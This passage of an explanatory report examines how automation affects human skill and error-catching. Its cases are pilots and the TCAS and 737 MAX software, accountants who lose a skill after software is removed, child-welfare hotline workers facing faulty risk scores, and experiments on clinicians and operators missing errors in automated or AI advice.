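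European guidance is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights. It recommends that airlines first assess the conditions carefully, and that they use flight data to check whether manual flying makes pilots less precise. Its recommendations are not mandatory. European airlines' own policies range from requiring full automation except for take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever they can.

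There is little evidence on whether any of this works. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). About 30% admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. All the European airlines said their pilots practised hand-flying both in simulators and on normal flights. Comments suggested that less experienced pilots practised least, and that some pilots avoided hand-flying because they feared the airline's data monitoring would flag them for small deviations.

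The survey identified obstacles to practice but did not test anyone's flying. Halldale also reports data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This is poor technique, but without earlier data from the same airline, it could be an old habit.

Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a training programme and uses a mathematical model to calculate how often pilots should practise. The model assumes that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30% in four months, a figure Leonidov attributes to Casner and colleagues. Their paper contains no such result. It says that mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in navigation errors, and it mentions a four-month gap in the 1971 experiment, so the figure may combine the two. The programme could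 still be good, but its timetable needs better support.

A fair test of whether extra hand-flying helps would be relatively simple. An airline could randomly choose which long-haul pilots get it, then give all of them an unannounced simulator test a year later. The test should include navigation and instrument faults, because a pilot can hand-fly an aircraft well by following the flight director's cues, without having to work out much themselves.

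### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

More practice can reduce pilots' mistakes, and so can changing the equipment that provokes them, as happened with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The system, which follows fixed rules, detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks possible, gives the pilots instructions by voice and on a display for how to climb or descend.

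Arino, Vallauri and colleagues (2007), in *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report*, trace the problem to an earlier version with the messages "Reduce climb, reduce climb" and "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Some pilots apparently missed the first word and climbed or descended faster. Version 7.0, which became mandatory in Europe in 2000, replaced both messages with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which removed the misleading words but no longer told pilots which way to adjust.

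Pilots kept making the same mistake: in March 2003 and February 2005, crews who should have slowed their climb to 1,000 feet a minute increased it to more than 6,000. In the second case, the aircraft passed another at the same altitude, 1.6 nautical miles away.

The main cause was the display, which marked the safe range of vertical speeds in green. For some instructions, the green area was in the "climb" half of the dial. A pilot climbing at 3,000 feet a minute who needed to slow the climb to 1,000 would see green among the climbing speeds and might pull up instead of pushing the nose down. Pilots had also received little specific training on this instruction.

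Arino and colleagues found 15 wrong-way responses that led to altitude deviations in French airspace in 2004 and 2005, or 3.8 per million flight hours. They estimated from how close the aircraft came that about 1.4 in every 1,000 such responses would end in a collision. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or one every 15 years in European airspace, which is about five times the tolerable rate. The estimate of 1.4 in 1,000 is uncertain because it comes from only 15 events, but even a much lower risk would have been hard to accept from a safety device.

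The solution was to replace all four versions of the instruction with "Level off, level off", which always means stop climbing or descending. In November 2006, 19 airline pilots tried the old and new instructions in a simulator, and 18 preferred the new one. They responded to it as quickly and firmly as expected, but slowly and weakly to the old one. One pilot, a native English speaker, responded to the old instruction the wrong way until the other pilot stepped in.

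Computer simulations showed only a small further benefit. In a realistic mix of traffic, an earlier correction had lowered the risk of collision from 22.0% to 20.8% of the risk without TCAS, and the new instruction lowered it to 20.5%. But the simulated pilots never responded the wrong way, and such errors were the main reason for the change.

The revision took years to reach every cockpit. In the meantime, EASA advised pilots to check the display and follow it, although the display was the main source of the confusion. In comments collected in EASA's *CRD to NPA 2010-03* (2010), Boeing agreed that the industry should deal with unclear instructions but expressed concern about the cost of the change. The pilots' federation IFALPA, in *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), gave the European deadlines as March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for older ones. It advised crews to check which version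 was on board before each flight, because for several years the same pilot might hear either instruction.

The new wording also produced a new mistake. The ACAS II Bulletin's *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014) reports that some pilots overreacted, going from climbing to descending or the reverse instead of levelling off, sometimes fast enough to risk a conflict with another aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that publishes the bulletin, responded with an animation for pilot training. No more than about 20% of the aircraft concerned had the new version at that point, so the bulletin gives no firm basis for comparing the two error rates.

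### Boeing's assumptions about the 737 MAX

Boeing misjudged how 737 MAX pilots would respond when its software failed, much as TCAS's designers had misjudged how pilots would understand a message. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was conventional software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly.

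Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly notice the movement, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, follow an existing checklist to switch off the motor that drives the horizontal tail. In a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assessment, the NTSB found that the company had tested this assumption in a simulator by activating MCAS without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the activation. A faulty sensor would also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so real pilots would have several apparent problems to sort out at once.

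They would also have to do so without knowing that MCAS existed. This was a gap in training rather than deskilling, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course with no simulator session.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down, more than 20 times. The FAA and Boeing reminded pilots of the existing checklist and relied on them to adapt while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Following the checklist, the crew had switched off the motor that adjusts the tail's stabilizer, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual control wheel. They apparently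 restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA cleared it to return in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree significantly. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA also required revised checklists and simulator training in which pilots experience MCAS and deal with a faulty sensor.

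The new training helps pilots recognise the problem, but the software changes matter more because they make the aircraft controllable even if a pilot is slow to understand what is happening. The design also no longer assumes that pilots will understand quickly, an assumption Boeing could have tested with ordinary airline crews before anyone bought the aircraft. In Casner and colleagues' airspeed test, which suggests what Boeing might have found, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

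### How faults reach the designers

European law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff to report certain safety events, including instructions from the collision-avoidance system, within 72 hours. Aircraft makers must collect and investigate reports of faults in their designs. A pilot who responds wrongly to a collision-avoidance instruction must therefore report the event even if no harm results, whereas a nurse who works around an awkward pump may have no such duty. EUROCONTROL also runs a voluntary scheme that connects the safety managers of airlines and air traffic services and shares investigators' findings with them, which encourages them to keep reporting.

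Reports alone might not have explained the TCAS problem, because pilots who believed they had obeyed an instruction would have had no mistake to report. But aircraft continuously record their speed, altitude and control movements, and many airlines routinely analyse these data after normal flights. Several large European airlines found wrong-way responses this way. Arino and colleagues pooled the airlines' data and found that nearly all of these responses involved the same three instructions and the same type of display, which pointed to the design. A single airline might have seen only a few cases and blamed careless crews. The informal training at British Airways against the A320 descent error had given Airbus no such pattern to examine.

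Recorded data shows what happened much better than why it happened. EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* measured how often pilots followed instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, but left the reasons for non-compliance to separate research. Someone also has to examine the data in time for it to be useful. After the Lion Air crash, investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days, and Boeing issued a warning about the sensor a little over a week after the accident.

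The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and carried on to Jakarta. They reported disagreements between the speed and altitude readings, but Indonesian investigators found that they did not report the stall warning or switching off the motor. The recorder had captured both, but nobody had read it before the next crew took off the following morning.

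## Case studies of analysts and other office professionals

Accountants who aren't tested the way airlines test pilots can lose a skill years before anyone notices. At one Finnish company, nobody noticed the loss until managers removed the software that had been doing the work.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a company with nearly 1,000 employees, which they called AccComp, where one unit kept the accounts of other companies. When the researchers visited in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do. The researchers described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and added more interviews for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), bringing the total to 25 interviews with 16 people.

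### Seven years of convenience

The task was fixed asset management, which means tracking things a company owns for years, such as buildings and machines, and how much of their cost it has written off. The yearly write-off is called depreciation. It is complicated in Finland because a company may deduct one amount in its accounts and another on its tax return. If a company writes off €10,000 a year for a machine in its accounts but claims only €6,000 for tax, the two records differ by €20,000 after five years, and the difference is hard to trace if nobody has kept track of it. The law offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

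AccComp automated this work with FAMSyst (a pseudonym), conventional software that applied accounting and tax rules and did not learn from data. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the figures for both purposes, produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its developer updated it whenever the law changed.

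The 2018 paper describes AccComp as using the program for over a decade, while the 2023 paper gives the dates as 2008 to 2015. The 2023 dates are probably right. According to that paper, the team leader who managed the program's introduction had only just joined the company at the time, and he had been there for nine years in 2016, so he joined around 2007.

The accountants gradually stopped following the calculations and rarely opened the FAMSyst function that explained the logic behind them. AccComp sent one accountant to outside training on the rules and had that person teach the others. Amy (all names are pseudonyms) remembered not paying attention during these sessions because the software already took the new rules into account. The accountants also sent off FAMSyst's reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had a question,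 an accountant called Mary pasted in FAMSyst's answer.

### Why nobody noticed

This was complacency but not automation bias as defined earlier, because no one reports that the accountants accepted an error made by FAMSyst. They had often made errors when they did the work by hand, but now the tax office hardly ever needed to contact them, and auditors had no complaints. John, the team leader, said, "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use." AccComp encouraged most of its accountants to take outside training but did not require it, and it never tested their skills. The accountants had little reason to suspect a problem, since their daily work never required the knowledge they were losing.

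Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with a diagram of feedback loops. Accountants can make a burdensome task easier by getting better at it, which takes time, or by leaving it to software, which helps immediately. If the software works well, they become complacent and pay less attention, and their skill fades. The task is then harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to leave it to the software. In a second loop, good results make managers less inclined to insist on training.

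The explanation is plausible, but the researchers built the diagram from this case, so the case cannot also be used to test it. They showed the diagram to professional accountants, who found it relevant and easy to understand. This suggests that the diagram describes something familiar, but it is not evidence that each arrow represents a real cause.

### A costly exit

In 2015, AccComp's managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single general system, ConsoSyst, so that everyone would use the same platform. ConsoSyst had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The managers had not understood how much the accountants relied on FAMSyst.

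The accountants had a chance to say which features they wanted in the new system, but they could not list everything the old one did. "We kind of did not even know it," one of them said. What people had been calling a luxury feature, which the new package left out, turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures. The accountant who had attended the outside training was unhappy with the decision to drop FAMSyst and soon left, taking much of AccComp's remaining expertise.

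As a result, nobody allocated the differences, and clients' balance sheets stopped adding up. According to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency began asking about this some months after the change. In the 2018 paper, an accountant recalls that it took a year to notice the problem, and the researchers say that two years of allocations were missing. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures again. AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's developer to trace the missing amounts and produce correct tax reports.

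Sue, who had been at AccComp for 15 years, knew the work well before the firm introduced its fixed-asset software, FAMSyst. She now felt unsure how to do it, which is an example of deskilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that another accountant had never managed fixed assets without FAMSyst and so had no manual skill to lose. When Carol, who ran the centre, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant replied that they came from the FAMSyst report.

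This evidence is better than a survey of people's fears because it includes work the accountants failed to do. But it comes from only four people who had experienced the loss, and nobody tested them before or after. Poor planning could also explain part of the trouble, since a checklist of everything FAMSyst did would have revealed the missing allocation. However, the accountants could probably no longer have written that checklist without help.

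AccComp was therefore locked in to FAMSyst before anybody there knew it. The program saved the accountants time, which they spent on other work. Their former knowledge was now mostly held in the software, by the company that made it and by one employee. This caused no problems while AccComp kept the software, so managers who looked only at the price of the licence would have thought it easy to leave. Like the workers in the formal model by Frigerio and colleagues, AccComp's accountants did worse at first without their tool, but they could not choose to go back to it because their managers made that decision.

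### How the skill came back

The accountants recovered partly by studying the software they had lost. They could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they compared its past figures with their own new calculations. They also copied its forms into Excel and worked backwards to the rules behind them, which resolved some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they read tax law and the FAMSyst manual, consulted colleagues in other departments and solved problems as a group. They then wrote instructions so that the knowledge would not depend on one person again. AccComp held workshops, made courses at the Chamber of Commerce compulsory, and paid FAMSyst's developer for advice on the most difficult cases.

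Rinta-Kahila and colleagues judged that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch. There is no figure for what this cost, but the team's manager complained that so much manual work was hard to afford on the thin profit margins of outsourced accounting. One accountant who used to do mostly basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked.

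AccComp was lucky in some ways. Because FAMSyst followed fixed rules, people could work out at least some of them from its old reports. A company that gave up a machine-learning model could also study the model's old outputs, but might not find any rule simple enough for a person to learn. FAMSyst's developer was also still in business and willing to sell its advice.

AccComp was not obviously wrong to let the skill lapse. FAMSyst seems to have done the work better than the accountants had, so arguably the mistake was removing FAMSyst without an equivalent replacement. Carol, however, believed that accountants should have this knowledge themselves and not leave it to a computer system. John was frustrated by the removal but came to see a benefit in it, because staff who understood the work could tell if a program got something wrong.

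Carol's position seems stronger because the accountants were legally responsible for the reports. They could also have maintained the skill without much work. Each accountant could have worked out one client's assets by hand every year and compared the result with FAMSyst's, which would have given them practice and shown them what the program was doing.

### Analysts who checked the algorithm

Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed an organisation in the international maritime trade for two years as it introduced an algorithm to help with data analysis and prediction. The organisation created new roles and redistributed existing expertise, rather than simply replacing its staff, so that people could audit and alter the algorithm. To audit it, they established a "ground truth", a set of answers they trusted enough to judge the algorithm by, and compared the algorithm's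 output with it. They also changed the algorithm itself and the way the organisation collected its data.

The ground truth let analysts see errors. Suppose an algorithm reports that 200 ships carried grain last month. Someone who only reads the report has no reason to object, since 180 or 220 would have looked just as plausible. But if analysts have separately worked out what 50 of those ships were carrying, and five were carrying something other than grain, they know the algorithm is making mistakes. They can then look for what the five ships have in common, which may suggest how to fix the algorithm.

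At AccComp, the accountants made no such comparison. The tax office looked at their reports but was likely to ask only about entries that seemed unclear or inconsistent. Even if the accountants had found an error in FAMSyst, they would have had to ask its developer to correct it. People at the maritime organisation could change their algorithm themselves, as the Sepsis Watch team at Duke could, so they had more reason to look for errors.

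Building a ground truth probably also keeps analysts in practice, if they have to reach some answers without the algorithm. But Grønsund and Aanestad were studying how the organisation arranged its work, and their findings do not show how well the analysts would perform if they lost the algorithm. Because auditing takes time, managers may be tempted to audit less if an algorithm passes every audit for a year, much as AccComp's managers saw no need to enforce training while FAMSyst was working well.

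Ground truth can be especially hard to obtain in military intelligence, where analysts may not learn what was in a building until after a strike. Outsiders seldom see these analysts work. The cause of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed, as is the part AI played, if any. Using the strike as evidence about analysts and AI would first require checking what official investigators have found.

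### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff can also catch errors without a formal audit if they have other good information about the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a predictive model trained on its past cases. For each child, the model estimated the risk of later placement outside the home and the risk of another call to the hotline. It converted these risks into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker saw the highest score for any child in the case.

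If a child's score for placement outside the home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that a fault had caused database queries to wrongly return zeros for some of the model's inputs. For example, the input data might show no contact with child-welfare services for a family with a long record of it. Most of the scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions workers made up to December 2017. Their analysis covered 11,802 calls, including some from before the model was introduced. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

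| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. They were about equally likely to investigate a call that should have had a mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made workers less likely to investigate than correct scores did, but only in the top band. Workers overrode 43% of mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so they still followed most of the mistaken ones.

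One reason may be that while an unnecessary investigation is hard on a family, failing to investigate could leave a child in danger. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, but they could decide on their own to investigate a call with a low score.

### What the hotline workers knew

The workers had heard the call, whose content was not available to the model. They could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct history even when the model was receiving zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the model existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all three factors probably helped, but they could not test each one separately.

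Workers could override a wrong score without knowing it was wrong. Someone who read about several earlier reports of neglect might decide to investigate without wondering why the score was only 12. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. Their overrides prevented some of the fault's effects but left the fault in place. Similarly, the anaesthetists in the operating room treated the patient's falling blood pressure before anyone realised that the drug pump had caused it.

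Before they had the model, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for a mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. It is unclear whether seeing high scores caused this increase, because workers investigated high-risk calls at about the same rate when the screen wrongly showed low scores. There may have been too few of these calls to reveal a difference. Something else may also have changed at the same time, though De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a change in policy or in the type of calls.

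The results of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is a better test than agreement with the corrected score, which is only another prediction and could be wrong. But it covers only the families that social workers visited, so it can't detect cases where a worker wrongly decided against investigating.

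The hotline had used the model for at most 17 months by the end of the study, while AccComp had used FAMSyst for seven years. Hotline staff also had to listen to every call and make a decision, so they kept practising. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the hotline adopted the model would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later recruits. A county could investigate it by comparing how often staff hired before and after adoption overrode wrong scores.

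It is also unclear whether explanations would have helped. If the tool had displayed the information behind each score, a worker might have noticed that a family's history was missing. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that workers might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the full records. Workers might also have ignored the explanations. AccComp's accountants had explanations available for seven years and hardly looked at them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think that having the explanations available may even have reassured the accountants and encouraged them to rely on FAMSyst.

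### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover many more kinds of office work than these case studies, but in less depth. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. The participants described 936 tasks in enough detail to analyse. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether the thinking took more or less effort than it would without AI.

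The professionals reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks they did with AI. They were more likely to do so when they were confident in their own ability, and less likely when they were confident in the AI's. They said that thinking critically took less effort with AI. Many described spending less time producing work and more time overseeing it, for example by checking facts or adapting a draft to a client's needs.

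The most common check, mentioned by 125 people, was whether the output met a clear standard, such as whether code ran. There were 114 mentions of comparing the AI's answer with outside sources, but only 23 people said they checked the sources the AI had cited. One teacher asked for a picture about hand-washing and noticed that it had no soap dispensers. A job seeker went to the websites of companies the AI had suggested and found no such job. People's reasons for not checking included lack of time, a belief that it was not part of their job, and not knowing enough about the subject to improve the AI's answer.

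Self-reports can reveal things that a record of someone's work would miss. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who uses an AI's draft unchanged may have read it carefully and judged it good enough. A log of edits would not distinguish this person from someone who had not read the draft. Surveys can also show why people skip a check, which matters because someone who is short of time needs a different remedy from someone who does not understand the subject.

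People cannot report errors they failed to notice, so a survey like this cannot establish how well they check. It also did not follow anyone over time. People had to remember or imagine doing a task without AI to say whether it took less effort with AI. Before answering, they read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code. The examples made the question clearer but may also have led some people to describe ordinary proofreading as critical thinking.

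The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking has at least two possible explanations. Confidence may make people careless, or people may be confident in AI mainly when a task is easy and there is little to check. Lee and colleagues accounted for the broad type of task, but two tasks of the same type can differ greatly in how much harm an error would do, and it is often sensible not to check a routine email.

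Less effort does not necessarily mean less skill. A survey of AccComp's accountants in 2012 would probably have found that they trusted FAMSyst and put very little effort into fixed assets. Those answers would have been accurate, but they would not have shown whether the accountants could still do the work in Excel.

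## Controlled experiments on catching a tool's errors

Researchers who plant errors in a tool's output know how many there are to catch, so they can measure what share people miss. Nobody at AccComp or at the hospital that used RadPlan could do this, because they didn't know the total number of errors. However, participants in experiments have usually had only a few hours with the tool, and nobody is harmed if they miss an error.

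### Watching four dials

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether complacency makes people miss faults. NASA's reporting system for aircraft incidents already had a category for complacency by then. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a PC. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail.

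Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile, a scripted program that did not learn from data monitored four dials showing temperature and pressure. A pointer on one of the dials moved away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually the program detected the fault, lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

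For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 missed faults to catch per block. The researchers told all participants that the program was imperfect and told them to catch whatever it missed.

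The group with varying reliability did significantly better from the second block on, and after 40 minutes was catching more than 80% of the faults the program missed. The group with steady reliability caught far fewer. A later paper from the same laboratory, in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (edited by Morrison, 1993), puts the average at about 32%. When people watched the dials without the program, however, they caught more than 75% of faults.

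Among people whose program had steady reliability, it made no significant difference whether the program caught 14 of the 16 faults or only 9. This is odd if complacency comes from trust, since a program that misses seven faults gives people little reason to trust it. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people decide early on how well a device works and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. The simulation may have reinforced this, because a fault that nobody noticed went away without further consequences, and someone who had stopped looking saw little sign that the program was missing anything. But with only about six people at each reliability level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

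For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off. People who were used to steady reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group, because they kept the habit of not looking that they had formed while using the program.

It is debatable whether these people were acting unreasonably. The researchers had asked them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so they may have just been putting their attention where it seemed most useful. In the second experiment, where watching the dials was the only task, people caught nearly everything whether reliability was steady or varying. But in the first experiment, the people with varying reliability did no worse at the joystick and fuel tasks, so those with steady reliability could probably have watched the dials more closely with hardly any effect on their other tasks.

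By a rough calculation, the better program and the person using it together caught 92% of faults. The program caught 14 of the 16, and the person caught about a third of the other two. With the worse program, the combined figure was about 70%. People watching the dials unaided caught more than 75%, so the better program was well worth having, but complacency made the worse one slightly worse than no program.

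Varying a tool's reliability on purpose would rarely make sense as a remedy for complacency. Suppose a good program misses 10 faults in every 1,000 and a complacent user catches 32% of those, leaving about 7. If the program instead alternated between missing 10 and missing 100, it would miss 55 on average, and a user who caught 80% of those would still leave 11.

### Ten minutes without the program

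*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a less wasteful way to break the habit. Participants did similar tasks in three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the engine readings without the program for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard had to do this. A third group kept the program throughout.

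All three groups caught few of the program's misses in the first 40 minutes. After doing the job themselves for ten minutes, the first two groups got the program back and caught significantly more of its misses than before. An early account of what seems to be the same experiment, in Morrison's collection, gives a detection rate of about 35% beforehand and then a "benefit" averaging about 62%. That 62% could be the new detection rate, or it could be the increase relative to 35%, which would make the new rate about 57%.

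The gain faded with time. In a further experiment with 12 ten-minute blocks, people took over in the fifth block and again in the eighth, and their detection stayed above its earlier level. Experienced pilots also benefited, although they had missed fewer faults to begin with. A group of eight pilots detected about 70% of faults when watching the dials themselves and about 55% with the program.

Ten minutes is too short to relearn a lost skill, so these people could evidently have caught more faults all along but had stopped looking. Retraining would therefore be the wrong remedy, though it was the right one at AccComp. Another experiment in the 1992 report supports this interpretation. People who switched every ten minutes between doing a task and leaving it to a program were not significantly worse at it when they took over again.

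It is less clear that doing the work caused the improvement, because no group had a ten-minute rest or a reminder that the program was missing faults. Either might have had the same effect. Switching very often between manual work and automation could also hurt performance. Another paper in Morrison's collection reports preliminary results in which people who switched a task to automation more often performed worse, though they may have switched more because they were struggling.

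Returning control only to people who need it saves time, and in this experiment it worked about as well as returning it to everyone. The oncologist at the RadPlan hospital who reviewed a case with the AI off after three instant approvals in a row had arrived at a similar rule. But to apply the laboratory's version, a hospital would have to know how many of the AI's errors each person was missing, and it would probably have to plant some errors to find out.

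### Wrong advice on medical images

Anyone who looked at the dials could see that a pointer had moved, but someone can look carefully at a medical image and still be unsure. Wrong advice about an image can therefore change what they conclude as well as where they look.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system that the researchers had in fact made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

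| Radiologists | Chose the correct category when the suggestion was right | Chose the correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. Overestimating suspicion usually leads to unnecessary tests, while underestimating it could delay cancer treatment.

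All of the radiologists were using their own judgement rather than simply copying, since they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

The table probably overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were difficult, radiologists would have misread some of them anyway.

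In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave this rating 19 times in both conditions, though there seem to have been only three of them.

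Experience also protected trainees in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents. When the images showed cancer, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents, but the accuracy of residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation did not fall. Even with correct AI output, early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers, although they chose the right next step for 92%.

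This makes sense, since people who know little about a task have little basis for contradicting the tool. If skill protects experienced radiologists, they should become easier to mislead as they lose it, so deskilling could make errors harder to catch. But these experiments compared different people at different stages of their careers, and experienced radiologists may also be more confident or more used to disagreeing with colleagues. Testing the idea directly would require following the same radiologists for years and giving them planted errors at intervals.

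### When the tool marks nothing

In both of the last two experiments, the AI drew attention to something that readers could then examine. When a tool misses a lesion, nothing prompts them to look, as when the green light stayed on in the dial experiments.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI.

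The study had only ten readers, and the researchers had chosen the examinations to include far more AI errors than a clinic would see. AI could also still improve screening as a whole despite this result, as it did in the Swedish trial. If an AI missed 5 of 100 cancers, then at the study's rates readers would find 3 or 4 of those 5 on their own but only about 2 with the AI, a loss of one or two. They would still find more cancers overall if the AI helped them find a few of the other 95 that they would have missed. With an AI that missed 30 of the 100, they would miss about ten more of those 30 than they would on their own.

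### Faulty advice from a language model

Language models give written arguments for a diagnosis, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, that tested how much harm this does. According to Sánchez, the 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model. The model's suggestions were unaltered for one group, while for the other the researchers added clinically significant errors to the suggestions for three of the cases.

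Physicians who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model and knew something about its weaknesses. The course may still have helped, since the experiment had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent in both groups. If people are about as easily misled by a confident colleague as by an AI system, hospitals may be able to use the precautions they already take with second opinions, such as having the second doctor reach a diagnosis before seeing the first one's.

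Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on difficult cases with or without GPT-4, by now an old model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

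Researchers who want to reduce automation bias need to count both the wrong suggestions people accept and the correct ones they reject. A warning that made physicians reject half of all suggestions would look like a success in an experiment that contained only wrong suggestions, but it could do more harm than good with a model that was right nine times in ten.

### Fifty-two software engineers

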